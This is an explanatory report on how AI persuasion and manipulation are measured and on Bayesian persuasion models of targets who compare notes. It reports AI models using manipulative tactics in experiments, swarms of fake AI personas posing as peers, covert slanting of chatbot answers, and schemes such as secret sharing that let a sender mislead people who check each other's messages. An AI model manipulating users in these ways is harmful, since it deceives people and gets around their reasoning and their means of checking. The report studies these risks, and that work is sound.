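# Does Persuasion Scale When Targets Can Compare Notes?

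## What does it mean for targets to compare notes?

Persuasion is any attempt to use communication to change what a person believes or does, and that person is the target. Most targets talk to colleagues, relatives and friends. Suppose that Dana, who works in an office of thirty people, wants the firm to move to a building across the river. She spends a morning talking privately with each of ten colleagues. By noon all ten like the idea more than they did before, and they then have lunch together without her.

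How much Dana has achieved by two o'clock depends a good deal on that lunch. Two colleagues may find out that she promised each of them the same corner room. Or all ten may learn that everyone at the table is in favour, and go back to their desks surer than before. In both cases they are comparing notes, which means telling one another what they heard, who they heard it from, and what they think of it.

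### Persuasion and manipulation

Dana may have done nothing wrong. If she showed people the rent figures and let them think it over, she persuaded them in the ordinary way. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving the target or bypassing their reasoning, as promising one room to two people would. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for testing chatbots, draws a similar distinction. It defines persuasion as any influence aimed at belief or behaviour, and manipulation as the harmful part of it, which gets around the target's capacity to reason or wears it down. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) instead reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation.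 The broad definition suits this report's question better, because honest and dishonest persuaders both have to reckon with what their targets say to each other, and it may affect them differently.

Manipulation has no universally accepted definition, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most theories roughly into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One influential theory holds that manipulation is hidden influence, but nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, and most people would still call them manipulative.

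For targets who talk, the difference between trickery and pressure matters more than the final definition. The encyclopedia's running example is Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. Irving might exaggerate the advantages of his plan, or convince Tonya that her friends will scorn her if she sticks to her own. Tonya can check both claims over lunch, the second one simply by asking the friends. He might make her doubt her own judgement so that she leans on his, and then somebody else's judgement is a fair remedy. But if he threatens to sulk and withdraw his friendship, her friends can sympathise all they like and the threat still stands. It never depended on Tonya's not knowing something. (Open pressure of this kind also sits awkwardly with a definition built on deceit and bypassed reasoning, which is one reason the argument over definitions goes on.)

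### Measuring what the lunch did

Suppose that by noon Dana has moved each of her ten targets 6 points towards the new building on a 100-point scale (the numbers are invented). If the shift falls to 4 points each after they talk over lunch, that is attenuation, meaning a persuasive effect that is smaller after targets talk than before. If it rises to 8, that is amplification, a term that also covers an effect that reaches more people after targets talk. Some of the ten would have drifted back even if they had eaten alone, because people forget things. So the fair comparison is with similar colleagues who heard Dana and then talked to nobody.

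Some of the twenty people Dana never spoke to will hear about the building during the afternoon. Spillover is a change in someone the persuader never reached, caused by contact with someone she did reach. The word comes from research on experiments, where spillover has long been a nuisance because the usual methods assume that treating one person doesn't affect the others. Buchanan, Katenka and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention*, define it as one participant's exposure affecting another participant's outcome. In HIV prevention, the exposure might be a drug that protects the patient's partners as well as the patient.

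Write N for the number of people in the office and n for the number Dana reached. Let r be the average shift, after all the talking, among those she reached, and u the average shift among the rest. Then

total effect = n × r + (N − n) × u

In the case where lunch cut r from 6 to 4, suppose the twenty others each moved u = 1.5 points on hearsay. The total is then 40 + 30 = 70, which is more than the 60 Dana had before lunch, even though each of her targets is now less persuaded. Attenuation in each target can therefore occur alongside amplification across the office. The break-even value of u is 1 point, below which the total falls short of 60. u can even be negative if the twenty hear that Dana has been working on people one at a time and resent it.

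Buchanan and colleagues separate several easily confused comparisons. The direct effect is the difference between the colleagues Dana reached and those in the same office she did not, which is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 points. The spillover effect is the 1.5-point difference between the colleagues she did not reach and people in a similar office she never visited, where nobody's view moved. The difference between the colleagues she reached and people in that other office is the full 4 points. A researcher who looked only inside Dana's office would report 2.5 points and understate her total effect.

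### Two senses of scale

"Does it scale?" can be a question about reach, meaning how many conversations a persuader can hold, regardless of the results. Dana can manage ten in a morning and perhaps twenty in a day before she runs out of time.

It can also be a question about proportion. If Dana talks to ten times as many people, does the total change grow tenfold? Economists who study public programmes are familiar with the scaling problem, in which an effect from a small trial shrinks or disappears once the programme expands. *Will It Scale?* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2024) traces the problem to five causes: the first result may have been a fluke, the people in the trial may have been unusual, the situation may have been unusual, the programme may harm people outside it too slightly to notice in a small sample, and costs per person may rise with size.

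*The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs* (List, 2026) distinguishes external validity from scaling, which people often confuse. External validity concerns whether an effect carries over to other populations and settings, so Dana's pitch lacks it if the pitch works on accountants but fails on engineers. Scaling concerns whether the balance of benefits and costs holds when a program expands from a pilot to the whole population. The pitch has a scaling problem if it works on one accountant per firm but fails on a whole accounts department.

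That second failure is the one that talk among targets could produce. Suppose Dana tries her pitch on one person in each of ten offices, and later on ten people in one office. She reaches ten people both times, but only in the second trial can they run into each other at lunch. Saturation, the share of a group that the persuader reaches directly, has risen from one in thirty to one in three. Dana could learn a lot about her pitch from the first trial, but almost nothing about how people who had all heard it would respond after discussing it. They might find flaws in it, and the total would then grow more slowly than her reach, or they might persuade each other, and it would grow faster.

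### What people can do for one another at the table

The most obvious danger to Dana is that her targets catch her in a contradiction. She told Priya that the move would mean more days working from home, and told Tom, who likes company, that it would mean fewer. Neither remark looked odd on its own. Once Priya and Tom compare them, the damage probably spreads beyond home working, since both now have a reason to doubt the rent figures too. Being caught in a contradiction can only hurt the persuader, but she runs that risk only if she varied her story.

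Someone may also raise an argument that Dana left out, such as the longer commute for everybody who lives north of the river. In private she could choose which considerations came up, but at lunch she can't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives exposure to competing viewpoints as one theoretical reason why manipulation might be harder in the world than in the laboratory, since people who meet several viewpoints may give less weight to any single source. New arguments therefore usually hurt Dana's case, but they can also help it. If the people at the table already lean towards moving, they may raise further reasons to move, including some that Dana never thought of.

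Outside knowledge differs from a rival argument because nobody could have reached it by thinking harder. One colleague's sister works in the building across the river and says the heating failed twice last winter. If Dana had called the place comfortable, that discredits her claim. But the sister could also confirm that the rent is low. Of all the exchanges that can happen at lunch, this is the one whose effect depends most on whether Dana was telling the truth, so a persuader with an accurate message has some reason to hope that her targets will check it.

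Targets also help the persuader without meaning to, by carrying the message to people the persuader never met. Finding an audience is often the hard part. The safety report observes that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and Simon likewise thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. A colleague who repeats Dana's case over coffee spreads it for free, and the listener may trust that colleague more than Dana. But Dana can't choose how the colleague words it, or stop it from reaching the finance director, who has read the lease.

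Finally, the ten can see where the others stand. If nine people at the table are in favour, the tenth has a reason to think the idea has merit, and perhaps a reason to keep quiet if it doesn't. This helps Dana if her morning went well, but if it went badly, lunch shows each wavering colleague that the rest are unconvinced too. A persuader might therefore plant a false peer, someone who poses as a fellow target while working for the persuader. With AI, a persuader could plant many. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., 2025) describes sets of AI personas that pursue one shared objective while varying their tone and content.

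### Who else is at the table

Which of these things can happen depends on what the other people heard. Colleagues who all got the same pitch won't find contradictions between their accounts. They can still think of objections or know something useful, but Dana left the same things out for all of them. They can also easily reinforce her claims, because "She told me that too" sounds like independent confirmation even though both accounts come from Dana.

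Only colleagues who got different pitches can catch Dana out, and they won't always do so, because different messages need not conflict. If she talked to Priya about rent and to Tom about daylight, and was right about both, then after comparing notes at lunch each has two reasons to move instead of one. Tailoring hurts the persuader when the versions can't all be true, or when the targets dislike learning that she tailored her pitches.

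People who heard nothing from Dana, such as the other twenty in the office or a husband at home, are the most likely source of rival arguments and outside knowledge, since she has had no chance to shape what they think about. They are also the only people the message can spread to. When Priya describes the pitch to her husband that evening, she both opens it to his scrutiny and passes it on, and we can't tell without evidence which will matter more.

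The more of a group a persuader reaches, the fewer outsiders her targets can consult. If Dana reaches ten of the thirty, nine of any target's twenty-nine colleagues have also heard from her, so there is about a seven in ten chance that a colleague picked at random has not. If she reaches twenty-seven, that chance falls to about one in ten. Reaching nearly everyone also leaves few people for the message to spread to, and gives anyone with a conflicting version many people to compare it with.

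### Why the question matters for AI

Dana was limited by the working day, but one AI system can hold millions of private conversations at once. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) write in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, allow interactive persuasion of the kind people practise on each other to be "deployed at unprecedented scale". By scale they mean reach, and the potential audience is large. ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers*. We can't tell from the size of the audience whether the total effect would grow in proportion.

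*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an episode in May 2025 when people who had asked the chatbot Grok about baseball or sinus treatments got answers that brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. A company could slant answers much less obviously by changing a chatbot's standing instructions so that it favours some sources or arguments over others. Grok's users could tell on their own that the South Africa material was off topic, but a user who gets a slightly slanted answer has nothing to compare it with unless somebody else asked the same question and got a different answer. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to show up in what the chatbot says, so outside observers could detect it by auditing its answers. Users who compare notes would be doing an informal, incomplete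 version of that audit.

Before targets can compare notes, they have to know that they talked to a persuader. Dana's ten colleagues all remember that she came by that morning and what she wanted. Someone who asked a chatbot about pensions last night may not think of it as a conversation with a persuader, and is unlikely to mention it over lunch.

Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", meaning that it takes place between two parties. They argue that a test without a human participant can't show whether manipulation succeeded, which seems right. But this two-party view leaves out everyone the human talks to afterwards. Most tests of AI persuasion leave them out too, because each participant talks to the chatbot alone and reports a view before speaking to anyone else.

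## What do current tests of AI persuasion measure?

Suppose that Priya, one of Dana's colleagues, takes part in a paid online study about politics. She reads a statement about rail fares and rates her agreement with it from 0 to 100. Then she spends fifteen minutes exchanging messages with a language model that tries to change her mind. Afterwards, she rates her agreement again and collects her fee.

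The researchers then compare Priya's change with the change among people who had a different conversation or none. This is an isolated-subject test because she completes it before talking to anyone else.

### Where other people drop out of the test

Participants join one at a time through sites such as Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, so Priya's husband and colleagues are almost certainly not in the study with her. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 6,923 people to be persuaded. That is a lot for an experiment, but only about one for every ten thousand people in Britain.

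Participants then give their first rating without consulting anybody. Some researchers also ask for reasons. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked American voters which issue or personal trait mattered most to them in the 2024 presidential election, and why, and then gave the answers to the AI. So the AI began the conversation knowing what each voter cared about, and the voter had no ally in it.

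Nobody else can speak up during the chat. Akbulut and colleagues also forbade participants to leave the browser window. They had invented the campaign groups that participants could donate to, which a quick search would have revealed. They also counted eight manipulative tactics in the AI's messages, including pressure to conform. Such pressure usually rests on a claim about what other people think, like Irving's claim about Tonya's friends, and participants can't ask anyone during the study whether it is true.

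Participants give their second rating within minutes, before anyone at home has heard about the conversation. Many studies then end with a debriefing, in which the researchers explain the study's real purpose. Lin and colleagues told their American participants that the AI was neutral and revealed only afterwards that it had been instructed to persuade them. (Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which conflicts with what they were told.) Debriefing is ethical, but it makes participants different from ordinary targets. By the time they talk to their families, they know the AI was trying to persuade them, whereas someone who asked a chatbot about pensions may never find that out.

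### Compared with what?

Every effect in these studies is a difference between two groups, and researchers choose the comparison group in different ways. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The difference they measured is close to what most people would mean by the effect of a persuasive conversation.

In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the control group read information cards that favoured one side. The study therefore measured how much more persuasive the AI was than the cards, and an AI that was only as persuasive as the cards would appear to have no effect.

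The election experiments by Lin and colleagues had no neutral group. Some participants talked to an AI that argued for one candidate and the rest to an AI that argued for the opponent, so the difference between the groups combines the effects of both AIs. In the American experiment, the share of people intending to vote for Kamala Harris was 3.1 points higher among those who talked to the pro-Harris AI than among those who talked to the pro-Trump AI. Within the pro-Harris group, however, the share rose by 2.1 points between participants' first and second answers.

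This design also comes close to testing what happens when targets compare notes. Thousands of people had just heard opposite cases from the same kind of persuader, in conversations of the same length, but they did not meet to discuss what they had heard.

### How far people move

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its university partners ran the largest of these tests, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. An average persuasive conversation moved people by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. According to AISI's summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, the biggest gains came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from general text. Post-training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51% and made one small open model as persuasive as much larger ones. Telling models to focus on facts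 and evidence raised the effect by 27% compared with simply telling them to be persuasive.

Personalisation, giving the model details about the participant so it can tailor its case, added less than one point. If that holds generally, a persuader could tell Priya and Tom the same thing with little loss of persuasive effect, and they would find no contradiction when they compared notes.

Lin and colleagues found larger differences in Canada (1,530 people completed the experiment) and Poland (2,118) than in the United States. In the standard version of the conversation, a candidate's share of intended votes was 8 to 10 points higher in Canada, and 6 to 9 points higher in Poland, when the AI supported that candidate than when it backed the opponent. These figures measure intentions stated minutes after the chat, not actual votes. People who initially opposed the candidate often shifted most.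 Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that opposition voters in this research and the AISI study shifted by 10 points or more in many cases.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether skilled humans could be as persuasive as AI. Across 18,978 conversations, they compared several AI models with online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. Some returned for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

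| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online workers picked at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely tracked the size of the effect. The accuracy of the claims mattered much less. The share of false claims in a conversation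 was almost unrelated to how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05).

Participants couldn't spot the false claims alone, but when Priya talks to her colleagues over lunch, one of them might know that the figure about rail subsidies is wrong. She also won't repeat all 37 claims, and if the number of claims was what persuaded her, the version she passes on may be much weaker than the one she heard. Hackenburg and colleagues tested neither possibility. They also note that their human persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, so the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, such as Priya's husband.

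### From ratings to actions

People give up nothing when they choose a rating on a slider, so some researchers also measure behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a human canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

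Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and behaviour in nine studies with 10,101 participants in total, running one study on each of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). People who had talked to the AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, were more likely than those who read cards to sign a petition on a policy, but not detectably more likely to donate to the cause. In the finance task, they were more likely to stake a bonus on the investment plan they had chosen. In the health task, the two groups did not differ detectably on either measure of behaviour, perhaps partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

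These actions are real, but they are small and private. Participants could donate a pound without explaining it to a spouse, whereas people often discuss larger decisions, such as moving their savings, with their household before acting. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee raised a broader concern about an early draft of the election study, warning that distraction, cynicism and reluctance might make the AI less persuasive in a real campaign than in an opt-in survey. AISI likewise doubts whether people would choose to have such long, fact-heavy conversations outside a survey.

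### Why one human may not be enough

Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "dyadic" in arguing against benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases that researchers run on a model without human subjects. In some benchmarks, the model responds to a single prompt, and researchers check the answer for dishonesty or tricks to keep a user engaged. In others, the model tries to influence a simulated user.

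Their results support their view that such tests can't replace human participants. When they told the AI to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its messages contained at least one. When they gave it only a goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% did. Yet the two versions were often about equally effective at changing people's beliefs and behavior. Counting tactics alone would have made the first version look more than three times as bad. The AI also used more manipulative tactics on simulated users than on real participants, which is another reason to distrust simulations.

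If researchers should distrust simulated users because real people respond differently, they should also be wary of assuming that a person alone at a screen responds as they would among friends. Some persuasive messages could undermine trust in those friends. Belief change was positively correlated with messages that maligned other people and with messages that sowed doubt about the participant's surroundings, and negatively correlated with appeals to fear and guilt. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis, so the tactics may not have caused the change. A participant told that a group of people can't be trusted might revise that view after talking with one of them.

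Akbulut and colleagues address this issue in one sentence of their limitations, where they acknowledge that their method "only partially addresses concerns about potential manipulation of groups" or of society. That could cover both an AI that works on a whole group at once and the more ordinary case of people talking to each other afterward, as when Priya tells her husband about her evening.

### The no-interference assumption

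The standard persuasion test assumes that one person's treatment (the conversation) does not affect another person's outcome (the second rating). Statisticians call this assumption "no interference."

Some notation shows how much work the assumption does. Let zᵢ be 1 if person i talks to the persuader and 0 if not, and let Yᵢ be that person's view afterwards. If people influence one another, Yᵢ can depend on who else talked to the persuader, so we have to write it as

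Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, z_N)

In Dana's office of thirty there are 2³⁰ possible patterns of who talked to her, or about a billion, and Priya might end up with a slightly different view under each of them. Nobody could run enough experiments to find out. The no-interference assumption cuts the billion down to two:

Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, z_N) = Yᵢ(zᵢ)

Priya would hold view Yᵢ(1) if she talked to the persuader and view Yᵢ(0) if she didn't. Researchers can never see both, but if they randomly assign people to treated and control groups, the treated group's average rating minus the control group's is an unbiased estimate of the average effect.

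In an isolated-subject test, the assumption is very nearly true because the researchers designed the test that way. Priya doesn't know who the other participants are, and she gives her second rating before anything they heard could reach her. The estimate is therefore sound, but it covers only the effect of one conversation on a person before other people can influence them.

The trouble starts when someone multiplies that answer by a million users. Suppose the conversation moves a person by d points, and talk with other people then adds s × p points, where p is the share of the people she talks to who have also met the persuader:

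shift = d × z + s × p

Take d = 6, as in Dana's office before lunch. If everybody has met the persuader, p is 1 and the final shift is 6 + s. If people who compare notes find holes in the argument, s might be −3, and the shift shrinks to 3. If they egg each other on, s might be +3, and the shift grows to 9. The isolated-subject test gives 6 in both worlds, because it ends before the second term comes into play. Recruiting more participants would pin down d more precisely and would reveal nothing about s. (The formula is also too simple. Contacts who never met the persuader might pull Priya back towards her old view, and a fuller version would need a term for them.)

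Follow-up surveys may not solve this, even though participants have had plenty of time to talk by then. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again asked 2,782 of the people who had discussed policy issues to rate their views, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A separate follow-up of the donation study, after about four and a half months, found no detectable effect on a new donation.

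Conversations with friends may have caused some of that decline, but nobody can say how much without a comparison group that kept quiet. The surveys also don't show what would happen at high saturation. Perhaps one Briton in ten thousand was in the study, so nearly everyone the participants talked to had never encountered the persuader, and p stayed close to zero. Users of a popular chatbot that slanted its answers would be in a very different position, because many of their friends would be using it too.

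### From test results to risk decisions

Developers and governments already use these results. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, it published harmful-manipulation results from this method in the model card (the document that describes a new model) and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Akbulut and colleagues hope such evaluations will help govern the release of future models. AISI runs its studies to inform safeguards and standards, although it sees little evidence so far that anyone is using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. It doesn't share most of its transcripts with outsiders, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could help somebody train a more persuasive model. That caution looks reasonable, given that post-training made a small open model more persuasive.

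Isolated-subject tests suit some of these decisions well. If a model barely moves anyone in a private conversation, its users have little to pass on to their friends, and a developer can probably focus on other risks. The tests are a weaker guide to total harm, which some of the law addresses. The European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers, so Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes instead, reasoning that minor harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. But simply adding up individual harms again assumes no interference between people. The sum is too high if a man who loses money on a chatbot's investment advice warns his brother off it, and too low if he recommends it to his brother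 before the loss shows.

Tests in private conversations are sure to rank two models correctly only if talk among users would change both models' effects in roughly the same proportion. This matters even to a developer who only wants to know whether a new model is riskier than the last one, and so doesn't need either model's total effect. For example, an old model might give every user the same four arguments, while a new one makes up fresh claims for each person. The new model might well be more persuasive in private conversations, then lose that advantage once its users started to compare what it had told them.

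## Can a persuader tell people different things if they talk to each other?

Dana told Priya and Tom opposite things about working from home, which they could discover over lunch. Economists who model this problem have found cases in which a persuader can send people different messages without losing any influence, even though everybody shows friends what they received. Working through the numbers helps, partly because it shows how much the persuader has to know.

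### Persuading someone who knows the rule

The models belong to a branch of economics called Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica (2019) describes it as influencing behaviour by providing information to people who understand how it arose and respond to it rationally. The name refers to Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Before learning the facts, the sender picks a rule for what to reveal and can't depart from it later. The receivers know the rule and know that the sender chose it out of self-interest.

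*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that even such people can be swayed, using the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that fully revealed the truth would lead to convictions for 30% of defendants. The prosecutor instead chooses witnesses and forensic tests that point to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

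Out of 100 defendants, the evidence then points to guilt for all 30 guilty people and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees incriminating evidence works out that the chance of guilt is exactly one half, and convicts. She convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty. The prosecutor never lied and reported every result in full, but he gained by mixing in as many innocent people with the guilty as she would tolerate.

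### Nine clients

A sender with several receivers can send a public message that everybody sees, or private messages that may differ and that only the addressee sees. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, compare the two in a small example. A company has nine potential clients for software that may be good or bad. Each client starts out thinking there is a 1/3 chance that the software is good, and will adopt it if that chance rises to at least 1/2. The company needs five adopters, after which the software will spread by itself. The company sends each client a report that reads either "good" or "bad".

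Suppose the reports are public. If the software is good, the company always sends "good". If the software is bad, it sends "good" anyway with probability q. By Bayes's rule, a client who sees "good" puts the chance of good software at

(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 2/3 × q)

This is at least 1/2 as long as q is no more than 1/2. So the company can get away with a false "good" half the time, and its chance of success is

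1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

With private reports, each client will still put up with a false "good" half the time. But the company no longer has to mislead all nine at once. Nine clients who each tolerate a false "good" half the time allow it 4.5 false reports, on average, for every bad product. A public message uses up nine in one go, four more than the company needs. In private it can send "good" to five clients picked at random and "bad" to the other four, and it can afford to do so 4.5 ÷ 5 = 9/10 of the time. In the remaining tenth of cases it sends everybody "bad". Any given client then receives a false "good" with probability 9/10 × 5/9 = 1/2, which is just tolerable, and the chance of success is

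1/3 + 2/3 × 9/10 = 14/15

Private messages therefore raise the company's chances from 67% to 93%. The entire gain comes from the company needing only five adopters. If it wanted as many as possible, it would expect nine with good software and 4.5 with bad, or six on average, whether its reports were private or public. In this model, then, a persuader who needs a majority does worse when targets compare notes, but one who wants as many adopters as possible does not.

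### What talk costs the company

Suppose eight of the nine clients form four pairs, and the members of each pair show each other their reports. Anyone whose partner received "bad" knows that the software is bad, since the company never sends "bad" about a good product. If the company kept to its old plan, it would succeed with bad software only when the five "good" reports went to two complete pairs and the unpaired client. This happens in 6 of the 126 ways to choose five clients out of nine, so the overall chance of success would fall from 93% to about 36%.

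A company that knows about the pairs can do much better by treating each pair as a unit. It can reach its target by misleading two pairs and the single client (five people), or three pairs (six people). The single client accepts a false "good" half the time, so the company can use the first combination with probability 1/2. Each pair also accepts one half the time, which allows the company two misled pairs, on average, for every bad product. The first combination uses up one of those two. The other pays for three pairs at a time with probability 1/3. Bad software therefore succeeds 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 of the time, and the overall figure is

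1/3 + 2/3 × 5/6 = 8/9

So the talk costs a well-prepared company about four percentage points, and an unprepared one more than fifty.

The company does slightly worse when one client swaps reports with each of the other eight, who don't swap with one another, than when the clients form four pairs. It can't fool the client who sees all nine reports unless they all read "good". Kerman and colleagues prove that the company does best to ignore that client and try to persuade the other eight. It can then send four false reports on average, so bad software succeeds 4/5 of the time, and the overall chance of success is 13/15. If all nine clients show each other their reports, the reports are effectively public and the chance falls back to 2/3.

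### Why a ring of friends gives no protection

More talk doesn't always lower the company's chance of success, although it has in the cases so far. If the nine clients sit at a round table and each shows their report to both neighbours, every client sees three reports, compared with two when they talked in pairs. Yet the company's chance of success is 14/15 again, the same as when nobody talked.

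It can manage this as follows. When the software is bad, then 9/10 of the time the company picks two neighbours at random, sends them "bad", and sends the other seven "good". Four clients see a "bad" report, namely the two who received one and the person on either side of them. The other five see only "good" and adopt. Each client is among those five with probability 9/10 × 5/9 = 1/2, just as before. (The proof that Kerman and colleagues print has the company send "good" to five neighbours in a row, which overlooks that the two at the ends can see a "bad" next door. Sending "bad" to only two people repairs the slip and gives the value they state.)

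Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, explain in general when talk matters. One receiver information-dominates another if the first sees everything the second sees. Members of a pair dominate each other, so the company can never leave one believing what the other knows to be false. The gossip dominates everybody. At the round table, client 2 sees reports 1, 2 and 3 while client 3 sees reports 2, 3 and 4, so neither dominates the other. Babichenko and colleagues prove that when no receiver dominates another, the sender can achieve everything it could with fully private messages, whatever it wants and whatever the receivers initially believed.

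Their proof uses secret sharing, a technique from cryptography. Suppose the company wants to give client 2 a recommendation that neither neighbour can work out. It tosses a coin to choose a 0 or 1 for client 1's report, and tosses again for client 3's. It then chooses the digit on client 2's report so that the three digits add up to an odd number for "adopt" and an even number for "don't". Client 2 sees all three digits and can add them up. Client 1 sees only two, and because the third came from a coin toss, the total is as likely to be odd as even. Client 3 has the same problem, because it can't see client 1's digit. The company can repeat this with new coin tosses for each client, and so send nine private messages in nine reports even though neighbours read each other's.

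By Babichenko and colleagues' formula, a sender could address a million people privately through only 23 newsletters if each person subscribed to a different set of eleven.

Closed groups protect their members better than the ring does. Suppose the nine clients form three teams of three and share everything within their team but nothing outside it. There are nine links, as in the ring, but now the company has to mislead two whole teams, or six people, to reach five. It can do that at most 4.5 ÷ 6 = 3/4 of the time, and its overall chance drops to 5/6. If each client also swaps reports with a counterpart in each of the other two teams, nobody dominates anybody, and the company's chance returns to 14/15. Kerman and colleagues suggest that mergers can add links of this kind to a firm, and that social media platforms can add them by recommending new contacts.

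| Who shows reports to whom | Links | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 14/15 (93%) |
| Four pairs | 4 | 8/9 (89%) |
| One gossip with everybody else | 8 | 13/15 (87%) |
| Ring | 9 | 14/15 (93%) |
| Three closed teams | 9 | 5/6 (83%) |
| Three teams with counterparts linked | 18 | 14/15 (93%) |
| Everybody with everybody | 36 | 2/3 (67%) |

Good software succeeds every time in all seven rows, so any rise in the last column means the clients end up with bad software more often.

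### How much the company has to get right

The ring result depends on the company knowing exactly who talks to whom. Suppose clients 1 and 5 are friends who also show each other their reports, and the company doesn't know. In four of the nine positions where the two "bad" reports can fall, one of the friends now learns of them from the other and drops out, which leaves only four adopters. The company's chance of success falls from 14/15 to 2/3, no better than with a public announcement. If it aimed for six adopters to leave a margin, it could mislead them only 3/4 of the time and would succeed in 5/6 of cases. Few persuaders could identify all their targets' friendships, although a social media platform comes closer than Dana does.

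The company must also commit to its rule before it learns whether the software is good. Otherwise, it would send everyone "good" every time, and clients who understood this would ignore the reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to real cases that come close to commitment. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies partial commitment, where a report follows an official rule with some probability and otherwise contains whatever the sender likes.

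Most persuaders fall far short of this. Dana, for example, never told her colleagues how often she would mislead them. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, with a single receiver, a sender who can commit gains at least as much as one who can't, and it seems sensible to read the nine-client figures similarly, as upper limits on what a persuader could achieve against careful people. A ring of friends doesn't lower those limits, but it may still do a lot of harm to an ordinary liar who was never close to them.

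Another assumption is that clients show their neighbours a report and tell them nothing else. When clients 1 and 2 have received "bad", client 3 can see it and won't buy, while client 4 has seen only "good". If client 3 says "I'm not buying this", client 4 learns that something is wrong, and the scheme fails. People comparing notes normally also say what they make of what they heard, and whether they'll buy is about the first thing most people would mention. I think this is the least realistic of the assumptions.

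Finally, the clients have to draw the right conclusion from what they see. At the round table, a client who sees three "good" reports should still think the software is at most 50% likely to be good, because all three came from the same company under the same rule. Many people would treat them as three independent recommendations and become far too confident, which would help the company. Others would distrust a company that sends different people different reports, and would ignore all of them.

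### When people choose what to pass on

People don't forward every message they receive. Zhang (2024), in *Persuasion in Networks*, assumes that they pass on a message only if it has persuaded them, much as people recommend products they have bought. The sender picks a few first recipients in a network too large to control, and some people never receive a message.

Zhang's example is a drug firm with two kinds of customer. Believers will buy the drug unless bad news puts them off, and sceptics won't buy it without good evidence. The firm would like its trial results to reach the sceptics but not the believers. But a message must go viral to reach many people, and the firm then has little control over who sees it. In the basic version of the model, sceptics and believers are equally likely to see it, so a firm that wants as many customers as possible on average does no better by working through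 the network than by making a public announcement. The network doesn't help if people mix mostly with their own kind, or if believers have more friends, because the message then reaches believers more often. Working through the network is better than a public announcement if the sceptics are sufficiently better connected than the believers.

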